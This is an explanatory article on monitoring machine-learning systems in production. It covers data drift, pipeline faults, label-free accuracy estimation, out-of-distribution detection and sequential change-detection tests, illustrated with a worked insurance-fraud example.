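# Monitoring deployed machine-learning systems: signal anomalies, semantic anomalies and human checkpoints

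## What is monitored in a deployed model

Monitoring a machine-learning system means collecting data about it while it runs and using those data to judge whether it still works as it should. The system is built around a model, a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. The model takes an input, such as an insurance claim, and returns an output, such as the probability that the claim is fraudulent. It is often a small part of the system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, defines the system as everything that makes the model useful: the data sources, the code that prepares the data, the servers, the application that uses the predictions, and the people who act on them.

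Software was monitored long before it included learned models. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on running large services, recommends four measurements for teams that can track only four: latency (how long a reply takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how full the machines are). These catch a dead server or a full disk but miss a wrong answer that arrives on time and in the right format. The chapter notes that even an ordinary web server can return the status code for success with the wrong content, and that only a test of the whole path from request to reply will detect this. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such measurements, gives the example of a shop's website that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when a customer clicks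 on them.

An engineer can write a test for the shoe shop that clicks on black shoes and then checks the cart, because the engineer knows what should be there. But when an insurance claim arrives, nobody knows whether it is fraudulent, which is why the insurer uses a model. The correct answer for a case is its *label*, and labels tend to come late. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a later chargeback, and a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan. Other labels never come. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) mentions systems in which people label only some of the predictions, or in which users see only a handful of the outputs.

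A system's own actions can also limit which labels it collects. For example, a recommender that shows a user one item never collects the user's response to the others, so the labels that do arrive are not a representative sample of the cases. Several teams described this problem in focus groups with 37 practitioners, reported in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025). *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of practitioners who turn prototypes into running systems, describes silent failures in which data errors left the pipeline running but gradually made the model less correct and affected business decisions.

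### Signal and meaning

If the lens of a self-driving car's camera blurs, neighbouring pixels differ less than they used to. This is a signal anomaly, and a few lines of code can measure it without recognising anything in the picture. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a different kind of anomaly, which passengers in Tesla cars met when driving behind a lorry that was transporting traffic lights. On the car's display, a stream of traffic lights seemed to pass through the car, and the driving system disengaged. The picture was sharp, and the detector was right to find traffic lights, though they were out of service. The scene was a semantic anomaly because lorries and traffic lights are both familiar, but this combination of them was odd.

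The *signal level* is the raw numbers that a system takes in and gives out, such as pixels, measured quantities, confidence scores and the length of an answer, judged without regard to what they mean. The *semantic level* is what an input or output means, such as the scene in a picture, the claim in a letter, or whether an answer followed the instruction. Better monitoring of individual components at the signal level does not amount to monitoring at the semantic level. Elhafsi and colleagues also cite cars that braked for stop signs printed on roadside billboards, and they went on to test a language model as a monitor for such scenes. A vision model that estimated its own uncertainty perfectly could still report those signs without flagging them, because the signs themselves are familiar.

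The distinction between signal and semantic anomalies comes from anomaly detection, the study of methods for finding unusual observations. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, if p⁺(x) is the probability density of normal inputs, the anomalies are all x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold low enough that the density of a normal input rarely falls below it. Earlier work had already separated single odd points from points that are odd only in their context (a freezing day in the Amazon) and from odd groups whose members look normal individually. The review added low-level *sensory* anomalies, which appear in features such as pixels, edges or characters, and high-level *semantic* anomalies, which appear in features such as objects,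 scenes or topics. A cut in a carpet's weave and a typing error are sensory anomalies, while a dog among pictures of cats is a semantic one.

The cat example also explains why semantic anomalies are hard to find. A white cat can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a white dog than to other cats, so a detector that measures distance between pixels may fail to flag the dog. The detector needs a representation in which similar meanings lie close together. The usual candidate is an *embedding*, a list of numbers by which a model represents a text or image. According to the review, learning such a representation without labels is inherently difficult.

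Ahmed and Courville (2019) take a stricter position in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, the review's source for the distinction. They argue that an object recogniser ought to tolerate a change of camera or image compression, and that only a change in meaning deserves a flag. What counts as meaning depends on the task: a bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies rooms, but a program that recognises objects should just identify the bed. This dependence on the task holds for monitoring generally, but flagging only changes in meaning is too strict for an operator, because a model that ought to cope with a dirty lens may not, and the lens needs cleaning either way.

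The meaning of "semantic" has widened slightly, from a new kind of object, such as the dog among cats, to an unusual scene with no new object, such as the one with the lorry. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) uses the narrower sense, a sample from a different class, and warns that sensory and semantic anomalies may overlap with the older types. Both the dog and the lorry belong to the semantic level because the raw numbers don't show what is unusual in either case.

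### Three ways for the data to change

An invented insurer illustrates the remaining terms. It receives 1,000 car-insurance claims a day. A fraud classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, takes 14 numbers about each claim and returns a score between 0 and 1. Each of those numbers is a *feature*, such as the amount claimed, the age of the policy or the customer's number of earlier claims. A language model then drafts the decision letter from the claim file. The staff can review 50 cases a day, or one in twenty. The insurer compares new claims with its *reference data*, which are labelled claims from a period when the classifier worked acceptably.

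*Input shift* is a change in how often different inputs occur, which statisticians write as a change in P(X). It is also called covariate shift, data drift or feature drift. For example, after a hailstorm the share of hail claims might rise from 5% to 15%, even though individual hail claims look the same as before.

*Concept shift*, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y given X), the probability that each answer is right for a given input. Suppose that 100 claims a day have nearly the same 14 feature values, and that 2 in every 100 such claims were fraudulent in the reference data. A gang then learns to forge garage invoices, and the number rises to 6. A monitor that tracks only the features can't detect this change, because the features look the same as before.

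A *pipeline fault* changes how the insurer records or joins the data while the world stays the same. Leest and colleagues illustrate it with a music-streaming service that wants to predict which subscribers will leave. Mismatched identifiers stop the software from matching some users to their listening records, so it enters their listening as zero. Recorded listening then falls, just as it would if users had lost interest. At the insurer, the same fault would make a customer with four earlier claims appear to have none.

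In their notation, X is the true value, X* is the recorded one, and the fault is a change in P(X* given X). Before the fault, customers with a recorded history of zero claims had made no earlier claims. After it, the group also includes people with long histories, so its fraud rate may rise. The insurer then appears to face a concept shift, although the real relation between history and fraud has not changed. It may need to retrain the model if the population has changed, or repair the table if a join is broken, but it cannot tell which from the recorded features alone.

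### Three questions that monitors answer

Monitoring can check whether the data has changed, whether a particular case is unusual, or whether the model has become worse. People discussing monitoring can easily confuse these three questions, but the answers can differ.

The hailstorm changes the distribution of claims, although no individual claim is odd. A claim for £240,000 on a small hatchback is odd, but it barely changes the distribution of the day's 1,000 claims. Neither shows whether the classifier has got worse. Suppose it misclassifies 2% of ordinary claims and 10% of hail claims. When hail claims rise from 5% to 15% of the total, its overall error rate rises from 2.4% to 3.2%. If it misclassifies only 1% of hail claims, the same storm lowers the error rate from 1.95% to 1.85%. The input shift, and any alarm it triggers, is the same in both cases.

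Operators can answer the third question directly only if they have labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators without labels use changes in the inputs and in the mix of predictions as stand-ins for the model's performance. Leest and colleagues call the correlation between these stand-ins and real performance loss weak. They also say that the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm, because a failed join that empties a whole group of columns may do little harm, while a short delay in refreshing one feature may do a lot.

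### One claim on its way through

A customer reports £2,400 of hail damage to a car. The claim passes through the following points, and the insurer could place a monitor or a person at each one.

1. **Intake.** Software reads the form and looks up the customer's record. A monitor here can check that every field is present, recent and within a sensible range. If the web form has begun to send pence where it used to send pounds, the amount arrives as 240,000. That is a signal anomaly in this claim and, since every other claim has the same trouble, a pipeline fault.
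2. **Features.** The claim is now 14 numbers. The insurer can compare the whole day's claims with the reference data to look for input shift, or check whether this claim's combination of numbers is a rare one.
3. **Score.** The classifier returns 0.12. A monitor can follow the distribution of scores from day to day without any labels. The insurer could also put a person here, before a high score leads to a refusal.
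4. **Letter.** The language model drafts a refusal that cites the policy's flood exclusion. The file is about hail. The draft is of normal length, arrived in two seconds and is perfectly polite, so nothing at the signal level is amiss. To catch it, somebody or something has to compare the letter with the file. One option is an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another system's output against written criteria. The same kind of reading might find a semantic anomaly in the input, for instance a file that places the car in an underground garage on the afternoon of the storm.
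5. **Approval.** If the claim is among the day's 50, a member of staff reads it before the letter goes out. Such a point, at which a decision takes no effect until a person has approved it, is a *human checkpoint*. It is only as good as the reading: *automation bias* is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong.
6. **Aftermath.** The customer appeals, or gives up. Weeks later an investigator may supply a label for the fraud score. A claim that the insurer paid without question will probably never get one.

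Any of the automatic monitors can also raise a *false alarm*, an alarm when nothing that matters has changed. Google warns that engineers whose pagers go off too often start to skim or ignore alerts, including real ones. Because of this *alarm fatigue*, adding a monitor can make the others less useful.

Nobody seems to monitor an entire production system. Naveed and colleagues divide these systems into five layers: data preparation, the model's predictions, the multi-step control of any AI agents, the servers, and the business use. None of their 94 sources covered a whole system. This gap matters for diagnosis because the flood letter could come from a fault in the language model or from a wrong document that intake attached to the file. The US standards institute NIST (2026) has proposed its own monitoring categories as a common language.

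Diagnosis depends on *observability*. A deployed system is observable if its records allow engineers to answer questions that nobody thought of beforehand. Engineers borrowed the term from control theory, where a system is observable if its outputs suffice to work out its internal state. People often use the word as if it meant monitoring, which is checking quantities that somebody chose beforehand. Leest and colleagues say that observability makes monitoring possible. The records are mainly metrics (numbers aggregated over time), logs (time-stamped messages) and traces (the path of a single request through all the parts). Suppose that the insurer's average fraud score drops on a Tuesday. A monitor reports the drop. To find out that only customers from one region are affected, and that their claims history came from a table that stopped updating on Monday night, the engineers need to have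 kept the table's version with every score.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether monitoring works. Mathematical arguments can establish what no monitor could infer from given data, but under assumptions that a live system may not meet. In controlled experiments, researchers plant the faults, so they know when the monitor should fire, but planted faults may not resemble real ones. Measurements of live systems involve real faults and real traffic, but usually include too few labels to reveal what the monitor missed. An incident report can prove that a certain failure is possible and often trace how it happened, but it can't show how often such failures occur, because periods without incidents aren't reported. Surveys and interviews record what operators do and where they struggle, but not which practices help.

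Of the 78 sources Naveed and colleagues found that presented a monitoring approach or tool, only 9 had evaluated the monitoring in live production. Another 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 45 offered no formal evaluation. The reviewers excluded techniques that practitioners had neither built nor used and that came without evidence of real deployment, so these figures cover methods with some connection to practice. For systems that generate text or images, most of the material they found came from outside the academic literature, and much of it was vendors' claims about their own products.

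## What theory says about judging a model from unlabelled inputs

An operator cannot work out how accurate a model is now from new unlabelled inputs, the model's answers to them and labelled reference data alone. The operator also has to assume that something has stayed the same, and methods for estimating accuracy without labels differ mainly in this assumption.

To see why, write f(x) for the model's answer to input x. Its accuracy is

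accuracy = Σₓ P(x) · P(Y = f(x) given x)

This multiplies how often each input occurs by how often the model's answer to it is right, then adds up the results. With enough unlabelled data, the operator can estimate P(x) as precisely as they like, and can compute f(x) for any x. But how often the answer is right depends on P(Y given X), and the inputs and predictions contain no information about that.

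If the classifier passes all 100 of the insurer's near-identical daily claims as honest, about 98 of those decisions are correct before the gang starts forging invoices and about 94 are correct afterwards. The features and scores are the same in both periods, so any method that calculates accuracy from them must give the same result for both and be wrong for at least one. Collecting more claims doesn't help, because the new data would also be the same in both periods.

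*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Someone who knows the reference distribution of inputs and labels perfectly, and also the new distribution of inputs, can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if their assumptions leave just one possible P(Y given X) for that data. This makes estimating accuracy as hard as finding the best possible classifier, since anyone who knew P(Y given X) could choose the most probable answer for each input. For one particular classifier, a weaker assumption can be enough, because it only has to determine that classifier's average accuracy.

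So no single method works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues demonstrate this with two overlapping bell curves, but an example with whole numbers is enough. Suppose the insurer's classifier flags every claim with a handwritten invoice and no others. Of 1,000 reference claims, 100 are fraudulent and 900 are honest, and 90 of each kind have handwritten invoices. The classifier therefore flags 180 claims and makes 100 mistakes, by flagging 90 honest claims and missing 10 fraudulent ones.

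Now the number of handwritten invoices rises to 260. If P(Y given X) has stayed the same, half of these claims are still fraudulent, so the classifier makes 139 mistakes: it wrongly flags 130 honest claims and misses about 9 frauds. Alternatively, P(X given Y) may have stayed the same, meaning that fraudsters and honest customers use handwritten invoices as often as before. In that case, which statisticians call *label shift*, the number of frauds must have doubled to 200, and the classifier makes 100 mistakes (80 honest claims flagged and 20 frauds missed). The insurer sees 260 flagged claims in either case, but the error rate is 13.9% in the first case and 10% in the second.

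### Recognising a single odd input

An operator who cannot estimate a model's accuracy might still try to pick out individual inputs unlike the reference data and distrust the model's answers to those. Researchers call such inputs *out-of-distribution*. They are difficult to detect because nobody knows in advance what they will look like, so the detector has to learn from normal examples only.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector can learn to recognise odd inputs from normal examples alone. They consider collections of possible situations, each pairing a distribution of normal inputs with a distribution of odd ones. They call detection learnable over a collection if a single training procedure gets ever closer to the best available detector in every situation in the collection as the number of normal examples grows. Detection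 is not learnable over the collection of all possible situations.

One obstacle is overlap. Let R_in(h) be the average loss of a detector h on normal inputs, R_out(h) its loss on odd ones, and α the share of odd inputs it will meet. Fang and colleagues show that learnability requires

lowest [(1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)] = (1 − α) · lowest R_in(h) + α · lowest R_out(h)

for every α below 1. In other words, being good at one job must not cost anything at the other. When some odd inputs look just like normal ones, it does cost something, because the detector must either flag the lookalikes and lose normal inputs or pass them and miss odd ones. The better choice depends on how common odd inputs will be, which normal examples can't reveal.

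Ruling out overlap between normal and odd inputs still doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable. An empty region in the reference data could be one where normal inputs are rare or one where odd inputs will appear. The same paper shows that, for detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

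A detector could instead rank inputs from most to least normal. The usual measure of a ranking is the AUC, the probability that a random normal input ranks above a random odd one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for the AUC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, even though it doesn't depend on how common odd inputs are.

According to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), detection is learnable if every odd input lies more than some known distance τ from every normal one. The paper's procedure for this case amounts to accepting an input that lies within τ of a known normal example and flagging the rest. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of input don't overlap and the density of either changes smoothly. Both results use a more lenient definition of learnability,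 in which the number of examples needed may depend on the situation. That number can be fixed in advance only if the normal inputs also lie within a region of limited size. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have properties like these.

The £240,000 claim for a small hatchback is probably separated from ordinary claims by a gap of this kind, but the gang's claims are not, because they have the same features as honest ones. Even a perfect detector would only identify unusual claims, and the classifier may be handling those correctly. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

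### Importance weighting

The most direct way to estimate accuracy is to assume that only P(X) has changed. The operator then reuses the reference labels, giving more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common:

estimated error = average over reference cases of w(x) · [1 if f(x) is wrong, otherwise 0], where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_ref(x)

In the hailstorm, hail claims rose from 5% to 15% of the total, so each reference hail claim gets a weight of 3 and each other claim a weight of 85/95, or about 0.89. With error rates of 10% on hail claims and 2% on the rest, the insurer estimates the overall error rate without any new labels as 0.05 × 3 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.89 × 2%, or about 3.2%, which is the true figure.

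The estimate was right because hail claims were as hard to classify after the storm as before. If the storm had attracted fraudsters, P(Y given X) would have changed and the estimate would have been wrong. The method also needs the reference data to include every kind of input the model now receives. If the insurer starts to cover electric cars, it has no old electric-car claims to reweight. Rare kinds of input are nearly as bad, because with only five hail claims in the reference data, one unusual label would change the estimate a lot.

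With 14 features, the insurer can't just count how often each combination occurs. A common solution is to train a second classifier to tell reference cases from new ones and turn its output into weights. Leest and colleagues used logistic regression for this and capped the weights at 5, which keeps a few cases from dominating but can bias the estimate. Under label shift, the weights must instead be P_new(y) / P_ref(y). Using the wrong kind of weights gives the wrong answer, as in the example of the handwritten invoices.

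### Confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer. A model is *calibrated* if answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. If a model is calibrated on new data, its average confidence on those data equals its accuracy. But deep networks that are calibrated on their reference data usually stop being calibrated when the data change.

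Garg and colleagues therefore use confidence more cautiously. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), finds the threshold t for which the share of reference cases with confidence below t equals the model's known error rate. The estimated error on new data is the share of new cases below t. Suppose the insurer's classifier gets 24 of 1,000 reference claims wrong, and 24 of the 1,000 have a confidence below 0.61. The threshold is then 0.61, and if 32 of today's 1,000 claims fall below it, the estimated error is 3.2%. Those 32 claims need not be the misclassified ones, because the estimate is correct as long as the counts match.

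They tested this on image and text datasets for which they had the true labels. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the new data included freshly collected photographs, sketches and artistic renditions of the same things. After recalibration on the reference data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 6.0 percentage points for average confidence and 0.8 for the version of ATC that scores confidence by entropy.

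ATC did much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar subgroups of familiar categories. In the hardest of four such datasets, its estimates were off by about 18 points on average, though the rival methods were off by around 30. Learning a correction from past shifts helped only partly. In another of the four datasets, a correction fitted to shifts among familiar subgroups cut a rival method's error on new subgroups from 24 points to 13, but ATC's error was 10 without any correction.

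ATC can be wrong even in a very simple setting. Garg and colleagues analysed a problem with one reliable feature and one misleading one, and proved that ATC estimates accuracy correctly however much the strength of the misleading feature's correlation with the label changes. But ATC overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature's range shrinks towards the boundary between the classes, so that clear-cut cases become rarer.

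These experiments don't contradict the impossibility result. In most of the image tests, a sketched or blurred dog was still a dog, so the right answers stayed the same while the pictures changed. Fraud is a harder case because fraudsters adapt. The classifier can't distinguish the gang's claims from honest ones, so neither its confidence nor the estimate changes.

### Disagreement between models

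Another approach trains several models on the same reference data and measures how often they disagree on new inputs. If the reference data determine the answer for an input, models that fit the data well should agree on it. The simplest version uses the disagreement rate between two models to estimate the error rate. In Garg and colleagues' tests, this estimate was off by 6 percentage points on the new ImageNet-style pictures and by 18 on Amazon reviews.

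D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, uses disagreement to raise an alarm and doesn't estimate accuracy at all. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe three steps:

1. **Train.** The last layer of the model learns a probability distribution over the scores for each input. The average prediction is the model's official answer, and random draws from the distribution provide alternative answers.
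2. **Calibrate.** From held-out reference data, the operator draws a batch of m inputs and K sets of alternative answers. For each set k, the disagreement rate is the share of the m inputs on which the alternative answer differs from the official one. The operator records the highest of the K rates and repeats the exercise with many batches to see what is normal.
3. **Deploy.** The operator computes the same maximum for a batch of m new inputs, and raises an alarm if it reaches the top α of the recorded values, for example the top 10%.

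If nothing has changed, α is also the false-alarm rate for a single batch. An insurer that tests every day has many more chances of a false alarm, a problem that test martingales address. Once running, the monitor doesn't need the original training data, which is useful when those data are medical records.

With α at 10%, D3M detected a known deterioration in 89% of tests with 10 tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals, and in 99% with 50. For heart-disease records from different hospitals, the rates were 38% and 69%. The 69% is an average over ten runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 33 points. This variation is a serious weakness for an operator who trains the monitor once and can't tell whether it turned out well. Detectron, an older method that also uses disagreement, detected 82% of the heart-disease cases with 50 records, but it needs the training data and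 must train more models during deployment.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on models that predicted death within 14 days for hospital patients. They first trained a model on admissions before 2018 and ran it on later half-years. Its performance hardly dropped, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data. Performance fell, and D3M detected the change. A test that reacts to any change in the inputs could not have distinguished these two cases.

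The proof behind D3M again assumes that the rule linking inputs to right answers has not changed, and also that the shift in the inputs is limited. Let κ be the largest allowed difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of inputs, and ε the model's error on reference data. A rise in disagreement guarantees that the model has deteriorated only if the rise is at least 2(κ + ε). With κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the rise must be at least 30 percentage points.

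A flexible family of models contains many rules that fit the reference data equally well but differ elsewhere, so nearly any shift can produce disagreement. An alarm from D3M therefore means that the reference data no longer determine the answers, though the deployed model's answers may still be right. Conversely, models trained on the same reference data can agree and all be wrong, as they would be about the gang.

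### Population change or pipeline fault

The discussion so far assumes that the data are accurate. Leest and colleagues drop this assumption in their music-streaming example, where recorded listening falls by the same amount whether users lose interest or a join fails. The true cancellation rate rises only when users lose interest, because they are then more likely to cancel.

They compared importance weighting with *optimal transport*, which makes the opposite assumption. Optimal transport pairs each new record with a labelled reference record, choosing the pairs that minimise the total difference in features, and gives the new record the reference record's label. This makes sense if the recorded features have changed but the outcomes have not.

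The experiment used a classifier that predicts cancellations. The researchers simulated a change in behaviour by oversampling users who listened little, and a failed join by setting the listening features to zero for a random half of the rows. They estimated the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged users who cancel with the share of cancelling users who are flagged. The table gives the average error of the estimates over 30 draws.

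| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting is almost exact when users' behaviour has changed. After the failed join, however, many more users have zero recorded listening, so the method gives more weight to the reference users with zero listening. Those users had really stopped using the service and were likely to cancel, whereas many of the new zeros belong to active users. The failed join has changed how *recorded* listening relates to cancellation, but not how *actual* listening does.

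Optimal transport handles the failed join well because it keeps an active user's label for an active user whose record shows a zero. When behaviour has really changed, it also gives that label to users who have lost interest, and so treats them as likely to stay. When both changes happened at once, each method did worse than assuming that performance had not changed. A more sophisticated estimator therefore doesn't protect against error if the operator doesn't know what caused the change.

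As a remedy, Leest and colleagues propose recording what the pipeline did and reproducing each change separately on the labelled reference data. Software can log whether a join succeeded for each row, how old a table was when the model used it, and which version of the code computed a feature. If the log shows that a join now fails for 30% of users, the operator removes the joined features from 30% of the reference rows and fills the gaps as the live pipeline does. The operator then adjusts for changes in the population using importance weights calculated only from features that the fault didn't affect. Running the model on the altered reference data gives an estimate of its current performance, and rerunning it with one fault undone shows roughly how much repairing that fault would improve it.

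They tested this on fifteen real datasets with artificial faults added. For the cancellation data with missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for importance weighting, 0.16 for optimal transport and 0.11 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the best of those tested, but for loan defaults with missing values, for example, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1. When four faults occurred together and the researchers specified only some of them to the method, its errors grew, but on average it still beat importance weighting as long as they specified at least one.

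A simulated twelve-week deployment showed how the repair estimates could be used. In week 6, a join was failing for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have gained little, while repairing a changed payment code would have gained the most. In week 12, refreshing an outdated table would have lowered the F1 score.

In week 8 of the same deployment, performance fell sharply and the method did not detect it. The cancellation rate had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons the researchers could not establish, and performance fell even without the artificial faults. Separating changes in the population from faults in the pipeline resolves one ambiguity, but the method still assumes that people with the same unaffected features behave as they did before. The fault information supplied to the method in the experiments was also correct, and a real operator may not have such information.

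### Half the insurer's claims read zero

One morning, 500 of the insurer's 1,000 claims show zero earlier claims. In the reference data, 200 in 1,000 did, and 1% of those were fraudulent, compared with 4% of the rest. Suppose for simplicity that the classifier passes every claim with a zero and catches every fraud among the others, so it used to miss 2 frauds a day.

If the insurer has attracted many new customers who behave like earlier ones, the classifier now misses fraud in 1% of the 500 claims, or 5 frauds a day. If instead the lookup of customers' records has failed at random for 375 claims, 75 of these would have had a zero anyway and the other 300 have lost a real history. At the old rates, those 300 include 12 frauds, and the classifier misses 14 in total. If a gang has opened 300 new policies and all its claims are fraudulent, the classifier misses 302. Importance weighting would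 give an estimate of 5 missed frauds in all three cases.

The insurer can conclude that something has changed. If claims are independent, chance alone would rarely push the number of zeros above 240, and any reasonable two-sample test would detect a jump to 500. The insurer also knows that the classifier is passing more claims than before. But it can't tell from this feature whether the classifier has become worse, by how much, or whether it needs retraining.

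Other records can help identify the cause. A customer's number of earlier claims can't go down, so if someone had four last month and has none today, the fault is in the pipeline. A log of failed lookups would show how many claims are affected. The insurer could then blank the history of 37.5% of its reference claims, rerun the classifier and arrive at the estimate of 14 missed frauds. This assumes the lookups failed at random. If they failed mainly for customers of one broker with an unusual fraud rate, the insurer should blank that broker's reference claims instead.

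None of this rules out a gang that started work on the same morning, so the insurer needs labels. Suppose its staff spend the day's 50 reviews on randomly chosen claims with a zero and can recognise fraud when they read a file. If a gang is at work, they should find about 30 frauds, which would be obvious on the first day. Telling new customers from a failed lookup takes longer, because the expected numbers of frauds are 0.5 and 1.4 a day, or 10 and 28 after 20 days. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines a few labels with the model's predictions for the remaining cases, may shorten the time needed.

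## What theory says about alarms tested every day

Every morning, the insurer could compare each of its 14 features with the reference data and raise an alarm if any of them differs significantly at the usual 5% level. Each of these tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the features are independent, the chance that none of the 14 tests gives a false alarm is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. The insurer would then get at least one false alarm on 51% of days, or about 15 days a month. If the features are correlated, the figure is usually lower, but still well above 5%.

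The standard remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 14 tests, the insurer tests each feature at 5%/14, or 0.36%. The chance of a false alarm on any one day is then at most 5%, whether or not the features are independent. But over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 78%. To keep it below 5% for a whole year, the insurer has to divide 5% by 5,110 (14 tests × 365 days) and test each feature at about 0.001%.

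Stricter tests miss more real changes. Suppose one feature records whether a claim is for hail, and the share of hail claims rises from 5% to 7%, or from about 50 a day to about 70. An uncorrected test raises an alarm at 64 hail claims in a day, so after the rise it raises one on about 79% of days. The correction for 14 features lifts the threshold to 71, and the test then raises an alarm on 48% of days. The correction for a year lifts the threshold to 81 and cuts the alarms to 10% of days, so the insurer waits about ten days on average for the first one.

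Each daily test also leaves out the evidence from earlier days, even though two weeks with 70 hail claims a day would be very unusual if nothing had changed. *Sequential* tests accumulate the evidence and remain valid however often the operator checks them.

### Betting that something has changed

A sequential test needs a measure of how strange each new case is. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the size of the model's error for this, which requires labels. A monitor without labels can use the distance to the most similar reference cases. The *conformal p-value* then gives the new case's rank among n reference cases. If no two cases are equally strange, it is

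p = (number of reference cases stranger than the new one + u) / (n + 1)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 that smooths out the gaps between ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the reference cases, every rank is equally likely, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds for any kind of data, as long as the cases are *exchangeable*, which means that putting them in a different order would not change their joint probability. Independent cases from an unchanging source are exchangeable.

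Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets that each p-value will be small. A p-value of p multiplies her money by 1.5 − p, so she gains if p is below 0.5 and loses if it is above. If nothing has changed, the multiplier is 1 on average, and her expected wealth tomorrow equals her wealth today. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*, and one that uses conformal p-values is a *conformal test martingale*. She is unlikely to get rich from a fair game, so if she does, that is evidence that the cases have changed.

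If nothing changes, the chance that her wealth ever reaches £c is at most 1/c, a result known as *Ville's inequality*. To see why, suppose she stops if she reaches £100. The game is still fair, so her expected wealth can't exceed £1. Since she can't go into debt, a chance of more than 1% of reaching £100 would push that expectation above £1. An insurer that raises an alarm at £100 can therefore check every day indefinitely, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how often real changes occur, so it may not be 99%.

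Suppose the insurer treats each day as one case and measures its strangeness by the number of claims with no recorded history. It starts with 99 reference days and adds each new day after testing it. The lookup of customers' records starts to fail on day 4. Only 3 of the 102 earlier days had more such claims than day 4, so its p-value is about 0.04.

| Day | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
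| 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | £0.88 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.15 | £1.01 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.69 | £0.70 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.46 | £1.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.40 | £1.43 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.48 | £2.11 |

If the p-values then stay near 0.05, her wealth passes £100 on day 17, two weeks after the fault began. In practice it would take slightly longer, because the faulty days join the reference days and make later ones look less strange. Since the multiplier is never more than 1.5, even a drastic change takes at least 12 bets to raise the alarm. Betting on individual claims would give the insurer 1,000 bets a day.

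The gambler can change her bet each time. In Prinster and colleagues' method, she divides her money among bets on small p-values, bets on large ones and no bet at all, and moves it towards whichever has been paying off.

### Delay after a long quiet period

In a fair game the average wealth stays at £1, but a few very lucky gamblers raise that average, and most of the others lose money. The gambler who always bets on small p-values typically loses about 4.4% of her wealth a day while nothing is happening. After a quiet year she has less than a ten-millionth of a pound left. If the p-values then drop to 0.05, she needs about 57 days to reach £100, compared with 13 if she had £1 when they dropped.

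Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period. They instead start a new gambler at every step, each with a small part of the original £1. Because the stakes add up to no more than £1, Ville's inequality still applies to the gamblers' combined wealth. The gambler who starts when the change happens has a small stake but no earlier losses to recover. With suitable stakes, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period's length, so it roughly doubles when that period goes from a thousand cases to a million. In a simulation where the average of the data rose by 1.2 standard deviations, this method detected the change up to about 350 times faster than a single gambler with a fixed bet.

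The single gambler in that simulation was a weak baseline for comparison. Prinster and colleagues use a betting strategy that keeps her wealth at or above £0.20, and in their tests it detected changes slightly sooner than a strategy without this floor.

An operator who can accept occasional false alarms could instead give every new gambler a full £1. If the alarm sounds when the gamblers' combined money reaches £1,000, with one bet a day, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 days, though one will happen eventually. A detector can have a long average and still often raise false alarms early. For example, one that raises a false alarm on the first day half the time and after 2,000 days otherwise also averages about 1,000 days. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore also limit the risk of early alarms. In the £1,000 example, the chance of a false alarm within the first 30 days is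 at most 3%.

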